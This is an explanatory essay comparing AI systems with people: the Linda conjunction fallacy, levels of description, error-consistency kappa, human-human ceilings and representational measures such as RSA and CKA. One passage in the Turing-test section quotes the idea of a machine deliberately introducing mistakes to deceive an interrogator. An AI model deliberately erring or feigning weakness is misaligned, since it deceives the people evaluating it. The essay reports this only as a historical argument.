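# Should AI systems match human cognitive structure and biases, or only human accuracy?

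## What does it mean for an AI to think like a person?

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with people by measuring how often a system is right and by studying how closely the way it reaches an answer, including where it goes wrong, resembles a person's. The work draws on psychology, neuroscience and machine learning, and it bears on how engineers should build AI systems and whether people can understand and rely on them. "Human-like" has several meanings in this work, and one well-known puzzle from the psychology of judgement is enough to distinguish them.

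In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 Canadian undergraduates a description of an invented woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright; she studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

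That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Tversky and Kahneman call the error the conjunction fallacy. They argue that people hardly consider probability here and instead report how well each statement resembles their picture of Linda, a rule of thumb known as the representativeness heuristic. Fairly direct evidence comes from a separate group of 88 students who ranked eight statements about Linda purely by resemblance. Their average ranking almost matched the one other people gave for probability (a correlation of 0.98).

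The error persists across different versions of the question, but its frequency depends on the wording and on who is asked. When students rated each statement on a nine-point scale, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The figure fell to 57% when the plain statement made clear that Linda might or might not be a feminist, and to 56% when students chose which statement to bet on for $10. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. On a similar question about heart attacks in a health survey, 65% of students made the error when asked for percentages, compared with 25% when asked how many of 100 men fit each description.

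### Four imaginary systems

Suppose four AI systems are given the Linda problem. System A always answers that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller. It is accurate, and on this item it resembles the 15% of students who answered correctly.

System B answers that she is a feminist bank teller, because it always picks the longer option. It has behavioural agreement with people on this item, meaning that it gives the same response as they do, right or wrong. (A stricter measure, error consistency, is whether two systems err on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would produce.) But B agrees with people more than a typical person would, since it matches a randomly chosen student 85 times in 100, while two randomly chosen students match each other only about 75 times in 100 (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75). When the question becomes a bet, B still picks the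 longer option, though nearly half of the students no longer do.

System C's answers shift as people's do across all of these changes. Over many runs, it errs about 85% of the time on the original question, 56% on the bet, and 25% on the count version of the heart-attack question. It shares part of the human bias profile, which is the pattern of which biases a person or system shows, how strong they are, and how they vary together. A full profile would cover many other biases. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's average responses to the two Linda statements with those of several language models. The responses differed in the same direction for people and models, but the gap was 0.95 points for people, 0.74 for the model DeepSeek V3.1, and 2.26 for its successor, DeepSeek V4-Flash. All three would pass a yes-or-no test for the human effect, because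 such a test doesn't measure the effect's strength.

System D compares the sketch of Linda with its stored pictures of a bank teller and a feminist, and reports whichever statement fits her better. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, people do the same. In that case, D has structural agreement with people, meaning that it encodes and processes the item in a similar way, whatever it outputs. If D had learned its stereotypes in a town where most bank tellers were activists, it would follow the same procedure as people but might well reach a different verdict on Linda.

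Even accuracy hides a difference of this kind. System A might apply the conjunction rule, or it might have stored "bank teller" as the known solution to a famous puzzle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes an altered Linda item that can distinguish the two. The choice is between "bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement", and the second is correct because the sketch now states it as a fact. A system that had only stored the old solution would get this much easier question wrong.

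### Cognitive bias and inductive bias

The word "bias" has two technical meanings in this debate, and arguments go wrong when writers switch between them. One is cognitive bias, a systematic rather than random departure of human judgement from a standard such as logic or probability theory. Whether a judgement counts as biased in this sense depends on which standard is chosen and on whether the person was answering the question that the standard applies to.

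That last point has been disputed for decades in the case of Linda. Perhaps students who see "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" take it to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case their answer breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman introduced the rating scale partly to test this idea, since people who rate each statement separately have no reason to read the first one so narrowly. The error barely shrank. They also asked doctors to rank lists of symptoms by probability. On average, 91% of the rankings broke the conjunction rule, even though 60 of the 62 doctors questioned said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one.

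The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer were not persuaded. In 1999 they asked people to imagine 200 women who fit Linda's description and to estimate how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. When the same person answered both questions, the effect disappeared. Hertwig and Kahneman then ran joint experiments with a third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, as arbiter, and reported in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001) that asking for numbers of women did not remove the effect by itself. So the fallacy seems real, but some of the people who give the usual answer may be sensibly answering a different question. Tversky and Kahneman grant that if someone asks what Linda is up to these days, "feminist bank teller" is a good guess because it tells the listener more. A machine that gives the usual human answer may therefore share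 the bias, interpret the question as those people do, or do neither.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. An example in Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, an essay in the philosophy of cognitive science, can be adapted to show why every learner needs one. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The obvious rule is that it returns its input. But the rule

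(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

fits those five results equally well, because the long product is zero for each of them. The rules part company at the next number, where the first gives 6 and the second gives 126. Nothing in the data favours either. A learner that expects 6 does so because it prefers simple rules, and a learner with no preference at all could not predict anything.

An inductive bias need not be an error. In Buller's example the computer returns 126, so the preference for simplicity fails there, but it would succeed in most other cases. "AI should have human biases" could mean that a machine should generalise from a few examples as people do, or that it should make the mistakes people make about Linda, and someone might want only the first.

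Tversky and Kahneman point out that resemblance is usually a decent guide to probability, because common things tend to be typical. Their Linda sketch deliberately makes the less probable answer the one that resembles her more, so a generally useful habit produces a cognitive bias. Machines can also make human-looking errors without a human-like design. *Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity* (Rich and Gureckis, 2019) traces biases in both people and machines to shared causes, including small or incomplete samples and learning only from the results of one's own decisions. For example, a manager or program that hires only graduates of one university learns nothing about how other graduates would perform.

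### Levels of description

Anyone who says that System D works "the same way" as a person has to specify the level of detail. In a 1982 book, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one must understand any device that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level is the problem the device solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in two piles comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, those conditions define addition. The middle level is the procedure, which includes how the register represents numbers and the steps it uses to combine them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals,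 and the choice of notation matters because multiplying is much harder in Roman numerals. The bottom level is the physical realisation. The register uses wires and transistors, but a child who adds a column of figures from the right, carrying where necessary, may be following the same procedure.

On this scheme, System A differs from most people at the top level. It solves a problem about probability, while most people, according to Tversky and Kahneman, solve one about resemblance. System D solves the same problem as most people, by the same procedure, and differs only in what it is made of. Classical cognitive scientists, who treat thinking as computation over symbols, ignore this difference when they test their models because the same function can run on radically different hardware (Dawson, 2013, *Mind Body World*).

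### Weak and strong equivalence

In *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, Varma (2014) describes the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's levels as parallel to Marr's. Pylyshyn also gave the debate a second pair of terms, weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. Dawson, following Pylyshyn, adds that strongly equivalent systems must have the same architecture, which is roughly a system's stock of basic operations. Buller defines "same procedure" precisely: every intermediate state of one process must correspond to exactly one state of the other, and the states must occur in the same order.

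Buller's computer shows the difference. If we change the final "+ n" in the long rule to "+ (2n − n)", the machine computes 120 + (12 − 6) for an input of 6 instead of 120 + 6. Both equal 126, and the two rules agree on every other number too. They are weakly equivalent, but a machine that follows the second goes through steps that the first does not contain.

If two procedures always give the same outputs, the outputs can't show which one is running. Cognitive scientists instead look for side effects, such as how long a response takes. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Buller describes, people saw a list of one to six digits and then had to say whether a given digit had been on it. They took longer for longer lists, but the digit's position on the list made no difference. Apparently they scanned the whole list even after finding the digit. A program that stopped at the first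 match would give the same answers with less work, but that improvement would make it a worse model of a person.

A program can also be compared with a person on the intermediate steps, which are much harder to match than the solution. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, recorded a person thinking aloud for twenty minutes while working on a puzzle in which letters stand for digits (DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT). They divided the recording into 238 states of knowledge, then wrote a program of 14 rules that reproduced 75 to 80% of the person's path.

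Errors are a third source of evidence, and the most important one for the question of bias. Marr observed that different procedures fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed a procedure the brain might use to judge depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it, and similar experiments supported the second procedure they proposed. Their account of the problem being solved did not change. Similarly, System C's human pattern of errors across the Linda variants is some evidence that it works as people do. It is well short of proof, because an engineer could tune a quite different procedure to produce the same percentages.

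Alan Turing's 1950 test for machine intelligence assesses only outputs. A judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. PARRY, a program from the early 1970s that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, passed a version of this test. Dawson recounts that forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews and could not tell PARRY from real patients better than chance. Turing also saw that a test like this can reward mistakes. He answered the objection that a machine would be recognized because it was too good at arithmetic by saying that it would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator" (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020, *Artificial Stupidity*). Such a machine could work out the right total and then change it, whereas a person who writes down the same wrong total has probably forgotten to carry a digit.

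### Three senses of "alignment"

Like "bias", "alignment" has several meanings. Value alignment means that an AI acts on the aims or values that people hold or would endorse. Representational alignment is a measured similarity between the internal states that two systems use to encode things. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the extent to which the systems' internal representations agree. Cognitive alignment means that an AI reaches decisions through reasoning similar to what a person uses or would endorse.

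Writers in this debate switch between the three senses, often within a sentence. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, for instance, hold that an AI cannot align with human values without a complete understanding of how human cognition works. Whether or not they are right, understanding how people think is different from thinking as they do. A good arithmetic teacher can predict which sums a pupil will get wrong without making the same mistakes. We also can't infer System D's aims from its resemblance to people, since it could judge Linda just as a person would and use that judgement to defraud her. The definitions leave open whether any of the three senses requires an AI to share human biases.

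Should AI developers try to make their systems think like humans, biases included, or is it enough for the systems to be right at least as often as humans are?

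## How is agreement in behaviour and errors measured?

How often a person and a machine give the same answer mostly reflects how accurate they both are. If two systems are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be right together or wrong together on about 90% of items (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). To find out whether they have trouble with the same items, we need to correct for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce.

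### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a measure that does this in *Beyond accuracy*, a comparison of people with image-recognition networks. People and networks sorted the same pictures, many of them reduced to outlines or silhouettes, into 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. For each picture the researchers noted only whether the answer was right. From these notes they calculated error consistency, written κ:

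κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that two systems both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share they would reach on average if their errors were independent, which is the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates.

Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 questions and each get 90 right. If their errors are independent, the expected share of questions that both get right or both get wrong is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The actual share depends on how many of their errors fall on the same questions.

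| Shared errors | Both right | Only one right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 81 | 18 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 6 | 86 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Accuracy is 90% in every row. Chance alone would produce one shared error on average, so κ is 0 in that row. With six shared errors, κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two systems are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, working independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement. We would therefore expect a κ of 0.56 if the model copied the person's result on 56 questions in 100 and worked independently on the other 44.

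Researchers still compare machines with people using a formula from Geirhos and his co-authors, which combines two older ideas. Jacob Cohen published κ in 1960 as a measure of how well two raters agree. In 1964 David Green, who studied hearing, argued that a theory of perception should predict responses to individual stimuli and not just averages. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, applied the formula to 45 vision models. They scored each model against the share of people who got an item right, so if seven people in ten recognised a silhouette and the model did too, the item added 0.7 to the agreement. They also show that κ is a rescaled covariance between the model's success on an item and people's success on it, so it measures whether the model tends to fail on the items that people find hard.

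That is weaker than showing that the two work alike. Geirhos and colleagues call shared errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. They give the example of quicksort and mergesort, two sorting programs that always return the same list by different steps. These programs are weakly equivalent. A positive κ may also come from the items. If some photographs are too dark for anyone to make out, two quite different systems will both fail on them.

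Even "necessary" needs a qualification, because two people with identical strategies will show a κ near zero if their errors come mostly from lapses of attention or slips of the finger. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, used data from people who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. They decided against testing longer viewing times partly because people would then make fewer errors, and most of those would be random. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a comparison of people and language models on everyday reasoning, raises the same worry about its human participants, whose accuracy was fairly low.

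### Unequal accuracy and small samples

κ corrects for accuracy but doesn't escape it. Suppose people get 75% of items right and a model gets 95%, and suppose the model errs only where people err, which is as human-like as its few errors can be. Observed agreement is then 0.80 and expected agreement 0.725, so κ is only 0.27. If the model stops making errors altogether, κ is exactly 0, whatever people do. If both are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero.

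So a model that improves beyond human accuracy will eventually lose κ simply because of how κ is calculated. Wolff and colleagues calculated that, on a widely used set of distorted pictures, the highest κ with people that any classifier could reach is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. The maximum falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. Researchers have to rule out this effect before taking a falling κ as a sign that machines are coming to think less like people.

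κ is also unstable when there are few errors. In the 100-question example, one more shared error turns two disagreements into agreements and raises κ by 0.11. With 1,000 questions and 75% accuracy, it would raise κ by about 0.005.

Researchers used to report κ without any margin of error. Klein and colleagues calculate one by bootstrapping. They draw items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculate κ. They repeat this many times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in earlier work. When they reanalysed a benchmark of 52 vision models, the gap between people and machines remained, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. They advise using at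 least 1,000 items, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%.

More published work now reports intervals, but large samples are no easier to find. Athreya and Malladi give an interval for every model, but they calculate κ from 80 silhouettes. That is enough to distinguish a κ near zero from one near the human level, but probably not enough to rank models with similar κ values.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

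Error consistency (κ) depends only on whether each answer is right. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) imagine one system that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes them for books. These errors count as agreement under κ because both answers are wrong.

Their remedy, misclassification agreement, keeps only the items that both systems get wrong and applies Cohen's formula to the answers themselves. Suppose the person and the model chose the same wrong answer on four of the six shared errors. If each used the same three wrong labels equally often, they would match a third of the time by chance, and the score would be (0.67 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.5. A teacher might similarly suspect that two students who keep choosing the same wrong option share a misunderstanding, although the question may also be badly worded.

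This measure leaves out every item on which only one system errs, so two systems with very different weaknesses can score well on the few items both get wrong. It also leaves little data, in this case six items out of 100. It can't be applied to the two-option Linda problem because there is only one possible wrong answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) instead compares answers on all items, and can account for the probability each system gives to each option. If the 100 questions have four options each and both systems are certain of their answers, expected agreement becomes 0.81 plus a third of 0.01, or about 0.813. The score is then 0.57 if the systems choose the same wrong answer on each of the six questions they both miss, and 0.25 if they choose different wrong answers on each, while error consistency is 0.56 in both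 cases.

This calculation assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but real questions often have one especially tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore estimates chance agreement from how often other models give the same wrong answer. It takes the items that at least one of two models gets wrong and measures the share on which both give the same wrong answer. In the running example, that share is 4 of 14. It is the product of the chance that both fail when at least one does (6 of 14) and the chance that they then choose the same wrong answer (4 of 6).

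Their correction suits their question, which is whether two models fail together more than models generally do. It would be a poor choice for testing whether a model shares a human bias, because that test needs to measure the lure's effect on people, and subtracting the effect common to everyone would remove much of it.

### Replicating a human effect

Another approach takes an effect that psychologists have found in people and checks whether it reappears in a model when the conditions change. System C passed a test like this when its errors on the Linda problem rose and fell with the wording, as people's do. Athreya and Malladi test a visual effect by showing models scatterplots with more and more colours and asking how many colour groups there are. Earlier research puts people's limit somewhere between six and twelve colours, so a model that replicates the effect should begin to fail in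 that range.

This method is useful because it needs only published averages. Athreya and Malladi had no record of individual human answers on this task, so they could not have calculated κ. But averages hide a lot. A model's effect can have the right direction but the wrong size, as with the two DeepSeek models in the previous section. It can also appear for reasons that have little to do with why people show it.

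One way to measure agreement in behaviour is to compare the shape bias of models and people. Researchers give a picture the outline of one object and the surface texture of another, then calculate how often answers match the outline rather than the texture. For people, the figure is 96%. The calculation excludes answers that match neither object, so, as Wolff and colleagues point out, a model can score highly by following the outline on a few pictures and giving nonsense answers on the rest.

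Some researchers compare people and models on each item but average over people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) correlates the share of people who solved each of 160 reasoning problems with the share of models that did. This uses more information than a single effect, but a correlation does not reflect differences in overall accuracy. It would be perfect even if models scored 30 percentage points lower than people on every problem.

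### Fit to people's choices

All of these measures can be calculated from a single answer per item. Many models also produce a probability for each possible answer, so we can also score how well those probabilities predict people's choices. The usual score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the answer a person chose. Lower scores are better, and the unit is the nat.

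On the original Linda question, 85% of students chose the feminist bank teller. A model that gives that answer a probability of 0.85 scores 0.42 nats, and no model can score lower, because the students disagreed. A model that gives each answer 0.5 scores 0.69. A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 0.99 scores 0.70, which is slightly worse, because it gave almost no probability to the answer that 15% of students chose. Measuring error consistency against a typical student would not reveal this overconfidence.

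*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a score to compare vision models with the spread of labels that people gave to small, sometimes ambiguous pictures. The human reference is 0.55 nats, the score that independent groups of people get when predicting one another. A score of this kind is also the main measure used to evaluate Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

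The score cannot show whether the variation comes from differences between people or from inconsistency within each person. Perhaps 85% of students would always choose the feminist bank teller and 15% never would, or perhaps each student would choose her 85% of the time. A model that outputs 0.85 fits both cases equally well.

### The human-human ceiling

Whether a κ of 0.48 between a model and people is high depends on how much people agree with one another. Researchers usually measure this by calculating κ for every pair of people who saw the same items and taking the average, which is the human-human ceiling. The ten people in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette data form 45 pairs with an average κ of 0.489, so a model at 0.48 would agree with people about as much as they agree with one another. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), in which people and models watched videos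 and predicted whether objects would touch, reports a model-human κ of 0.484 and a human-human κ of 0.906. The models therefore reached only about half the ceiling, although the best of them was within one percentage point of human accuracy.

For this reason, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) divides each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people for the same kind and degree of distortion. It leaves out pictures so badly distorted that people can only guess. People's errors on those pictures are no longer systematic, so the agreement between people is close to zero and dividing by it gives a meaningless ratio. Very easy pictures are also of little use, because hardly anyone gets them wrong.

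"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, because a model can exceed it. System B did so on the Linda problem, because always giving the majority answer produces more agreement with individuals than they have with one another. On the distorted pictures that Wolff and colleagues studied, average agreement between people is 0.43, well below the mathematical maximum of 0.674. A model that scored between those two figures would agree with people more than a typical person does, which is an odd kind of human-likeness.

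The same thing happens when researchers score a model against an average of several people, since averaging removes individual quirks. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge scientific figures, found that an AI system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two individual raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper warns against comparing these numbers directly. A fairer comparison scores each person against the average of the others. Athreya and Malladi did this and got 0.487, almost the same as their pairwise figure, so the choice of method made little difference for their ten people, though it may matter more in other studies.

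### Choosing the reference population

An average over people also hides how much they differ. In the silhouette data, κ ranges from 0.150 to 0.812 across the 45 pairs of people, so a model that agrees only modestly with the group may still be closer to some of its members than they are to each other. Some designs can't be used to measure this variation. In *LAION-C* (2025), for example, another test with distorted pictures, each participant saw different images, so there is only one human answer per image. Researchers can compare models with those answers, but they can't tell which answers were typical or calculate a ceiling from agreement between people.

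Groups of people also differ in accuracy. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares models with five age groups. GPT-5.5 scored 87.1%, above the human average of 85.2% but below the 88.5% scored by people in their twenties, though its margin of error covers both human figures. Because κ depends on how closely two accuracies match, comparing a model with a different age group could also change κ.

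Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, object to the usual practice of recruiting people and giving them the same instructions as the model. They argue that instructions make people more alike, so such studies partly measure the effect of the instructions. They instead used passages that readers of 120 web documents had highlighted for their own purposes, and asked models to pick out the important sentences in the same documents.

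No answer is right or wrong here, so the chance correction can't be based on accuracy. Nakayashiki and Watanabe instead correct for each sentence's position and length, because two readers who both favour short, early sentences will overlap without sharing any view of what matters. In a typical document of 70 sentences, two readers who each mark 14 have about 4.1 in common. Position and length account for about 3.5 of those, which leaves a human-human figure of about 0.6 sentences. Whether this figure is the right reference depends on the model's job. A system that summarises articles for the public should perhaps resemble ordinary readers, while one that applies a written rulebook is better compared with people who have read the rulebook.

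The same choice of comparison group arises with the Linda problem. System C errs about as often as Tversky and Kahneman's undergraduates, but its bias would look exaggerated compared with that of their statistically trained graduate students. Both groups were students in North America four decades ago, so a close match with them does not show that the system matches people elsewhere, who might read the question differently or hold other stereotypes about bank tellers.

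## How is agreement in internal structure measured?

All the measures described so far use only a system's answers, so they can't distinguish System D, which judges Linda by resemblance, from a system that reaches the same answers another way. Researchers look for structural agreement by comparing representations, the internal states that systems use to encode items. This is harder than comparing answers because a brain and a language model have no matching parts.

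### Five choices in every comparison

Muttenthaler and colleagues divide such comparisons into five parts that researchers choose: the data (the items both systems receive), the two systems, the measurements taken from each, the representations inferred from those measurements, and an alignment function, which turns the two representations into a single number.

One example is a 2008 study by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, which compared how monkeys and people responded to pictures of objects on plain backgrounds. The researchers measured activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They used electrodes to record the monkeys' neurons and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, to record the human responses. From each set of recordings they inferred a table of distances between the pictures, and they measured alignment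 as the correlation between the two tables.

Each choice can change the result. In ordinary photographs shape and texture usually go together, so a network that relies on texture may seem to encode objects as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues also cite a study of the language model BERT in which neurons seemed to encode song titles on one dataset and dates of historical events on another.

### Representational similarity analysis

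Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare systems whose parts don't match, because it compares relations between items. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) sets out the steps. Each item produces an activity pattern, which is a list of numbers, one for each brain location or network unit. For every pair of items, researchers calculate how far apart the two patterns are, for instance as 1 minus their correlation or as the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. These distances form a dissimilarity matrix for each system. Researchers then correlate the two systems' matrices, which is possible because both cover the same pairs of items.

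Suppose the items are a tomato, a banana, a red fire engine and a yellow taxi. They make six pairs, and the distances (invented here) might be as follows.

| Pair | Person: distance | Person: rank | Model: distance | Model: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato, banana | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Fire engine, taxi | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Tomato, fire engine | 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Banana, taxi | 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
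| Tomato, taxi | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Banana, fire engine | 1.0 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The differences in rank are 2, 0, 2, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 10. Spearman's rank correlation is then 1 − (6 × 10) / (6 × 35), or about 0.71. That is fairly high, but the model puts the tomato closer to the fire engine than to the banana, so it seems to give colour more weight than the person does, which the score alone would not show.

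Nili and colleagues recommend ranks because brain measurements may distort the true distances while keeping their order. Ranks also remove the difference in scale between the person's distances, which run from 0.2 to 1.0, and the model's, which run from 3 to 9. The score still depends on the choice of rank correlation. Kendall's τ-a compares the six distances two at a time, which makes 15 comparisons. The person and the model agree on the order in 11 and disagree in 4, so the score for the same data is (11 − 4) / 15, or 0.47.

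Four items are far too few for a real study, because four labels can be assigned in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match would arise by chance one time in 24. Nili and colleagues demonstrate the method with 92 images, which make 4,186 pairs. The choice of items also matters. With two red fruits and two yellow vehicles, a system that sorts by colour and one that sorts by kind would produce nearly the same matrix.

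### Centred kernel alignment and linear prediction

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, adapted a related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), to neural networks. Its simplest form, linear CKA, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X is a table of one system's activity, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and Y is the same for the other system. Researchers first centre each table by subtracting each column's average from its entries. YᵀX then reflects how strongly each unit in one system varies with each unit in the other. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

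We can compute centered kernel alignment (CKA) by calculating how similar each system's internal patterns are for every pair of items, then measuring how closely the two tables of similarities correspond. Like representational similarity analysis (RSA), CKA compares relations between items, but it uses the sizes of the similarities and not just their order. A few strong directions of variation in the patterns can dominate the score.

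Linear CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances don't change if we rotate a system's patterns or multiply them all by the same number. Rotating here means describing the same arrangement of points along different axes, and it includes shuffling the units. Kornblith and colleagues argue that these changes shouldn't affect a measure, since two networks that start training from different random settings need not store the same feature in the same unit.

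"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" argues that a similarity measure should not ignore stretching, in which some directions grow relative to others, because separately trained networks tend to agree on which directions are large, and that information is useful. The paper also proves that a measure unaffected by every reversible linear change becomes useless once a system has at least as many independent units as there are items, because all such systems then get the same score.

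Neuroscientists often use linear prediction instead. They use some of the pictures to fit a weighted sum of a model's units to the response at each brain location, then correlate predicted with actual responses on the remaining pictures. They need to test on new pictures because thousands of adjustable weights could fit a few hundred responses perfectly. With ordinary least-squares fitting, stretching or mixing the model's units in any reversible way leaves the score unchanged, because the fitted weights compensate. The score measures only how well the model predicts the brain, so a model might predict a brain region well and still contain a great deal that the region's activity could not predict.

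### Odd-one-out judgements

Brain recordings are expensive and often blurred, so psychologists also infer human representations from simple choices. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a large set of such choices about 1,854 objects. People saw photographs of three objects and picked the one least similar to the other two. The third object can change how similar the other two seem. People might pair tomato with milk when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

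The 1,854 objects make about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so nobody could test them all. Researchers instead give each object a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them close to zero, and adjust the weights until they predict the choices people did make. The probability that people pair objects i and j, leaving out k, is

p = exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ·wₖ) + exp(wⱼ·wₖ)]

where wᵢ·wⱼ is large if both objects have high weights on the same dimensions. If the three products are 2, 1 and 0, people should pair i and j about 67% of the time.

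Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, fitted 4.7 million human judgements in this way and found 68 dimensions. They then gave the same task to VGG-16, an older image-recognition network. For each triplet, they used the activity in the network's second-to-last layer to find the most similar pair, and counted the remaining picture as the odd one out. Fitting 20 million of these choices gave 70 dimensions. Two raters judged that the human dimensions mostly concerned what things are, while the network's were more often visual, such as "green" or "round", or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency. The RSA score of 0.71 in the fire-engine example did not show this kind of difference.

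How often people agree with each other also sets a ceiling on how accurately a model can predict their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal states of the language model LLaMA3-70B to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were less accurate than the estimated ceiling of 67.67%. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

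The human dimensions are inferred from behaviour, but researchers have also checked the judgements against brain activity. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, the similarities people perceived between objects matched similarities between fMRI patterns in large parts of the visual system. The perceived similarities also matched magnetic recordings of brain activity from 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

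### When the measures disagree

Muttenthaler and colleagues give a simple example in which linear prediction and RSA give opposite results. In one system, 99% of the neurons carry signal A and 1% carry signal B. In the other, the proportions are reversed. Linear prediction would be perfect because both signals can be recovered from either system. The systems would look very different under RSA because A dominates the distances in one and B in the other. Linear CKA would be about 0.02 if the signals are uncorrelated and equally strong in each neuron (2 × 99 / (99² + 1)). *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that near-perfect linear CKA guarantees good linear prediction, so the reverse conflict can't occur at that level.

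In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) applied several measures to 35 vision models. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, then tested whether each measure gave higher similarity scores to pairs of models from the same family. Their separation score, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

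| Measure | How it compares two systems | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Compares distances between items | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Compares similarities between items | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairs up individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotates one set of patterns to fit the other | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | Fits any weighted sum of units | 2.09 |

Among the three measures that fit one system to the other, those that allow more freedom in the fitting separate the families less well. Linear prediction may separate them poorly because the families hold much the same information in different arrangements, though Wu and colleagues leave open whether the measure itself is at fault. Linear prediction may still be a reasonable choice for testing whether a model contains the information in a human brain region. RSA or CKA is better for testing whether the model organises that information in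 the same way.

Wu and colleagues also combined the measures. For each measure, they built a network linking similar models, then repeatedly adjusted each network towards the others, so that links supported by several measures survived. This raised d′ to 12.42, a level simple averaging did not reach. Some of the gain probably arises because the procedure concentrates on each model's five nearest neighbours, which sharpens clusters. A high d′ also shows only that a method recovers known model families, not that it measures similarity to people.

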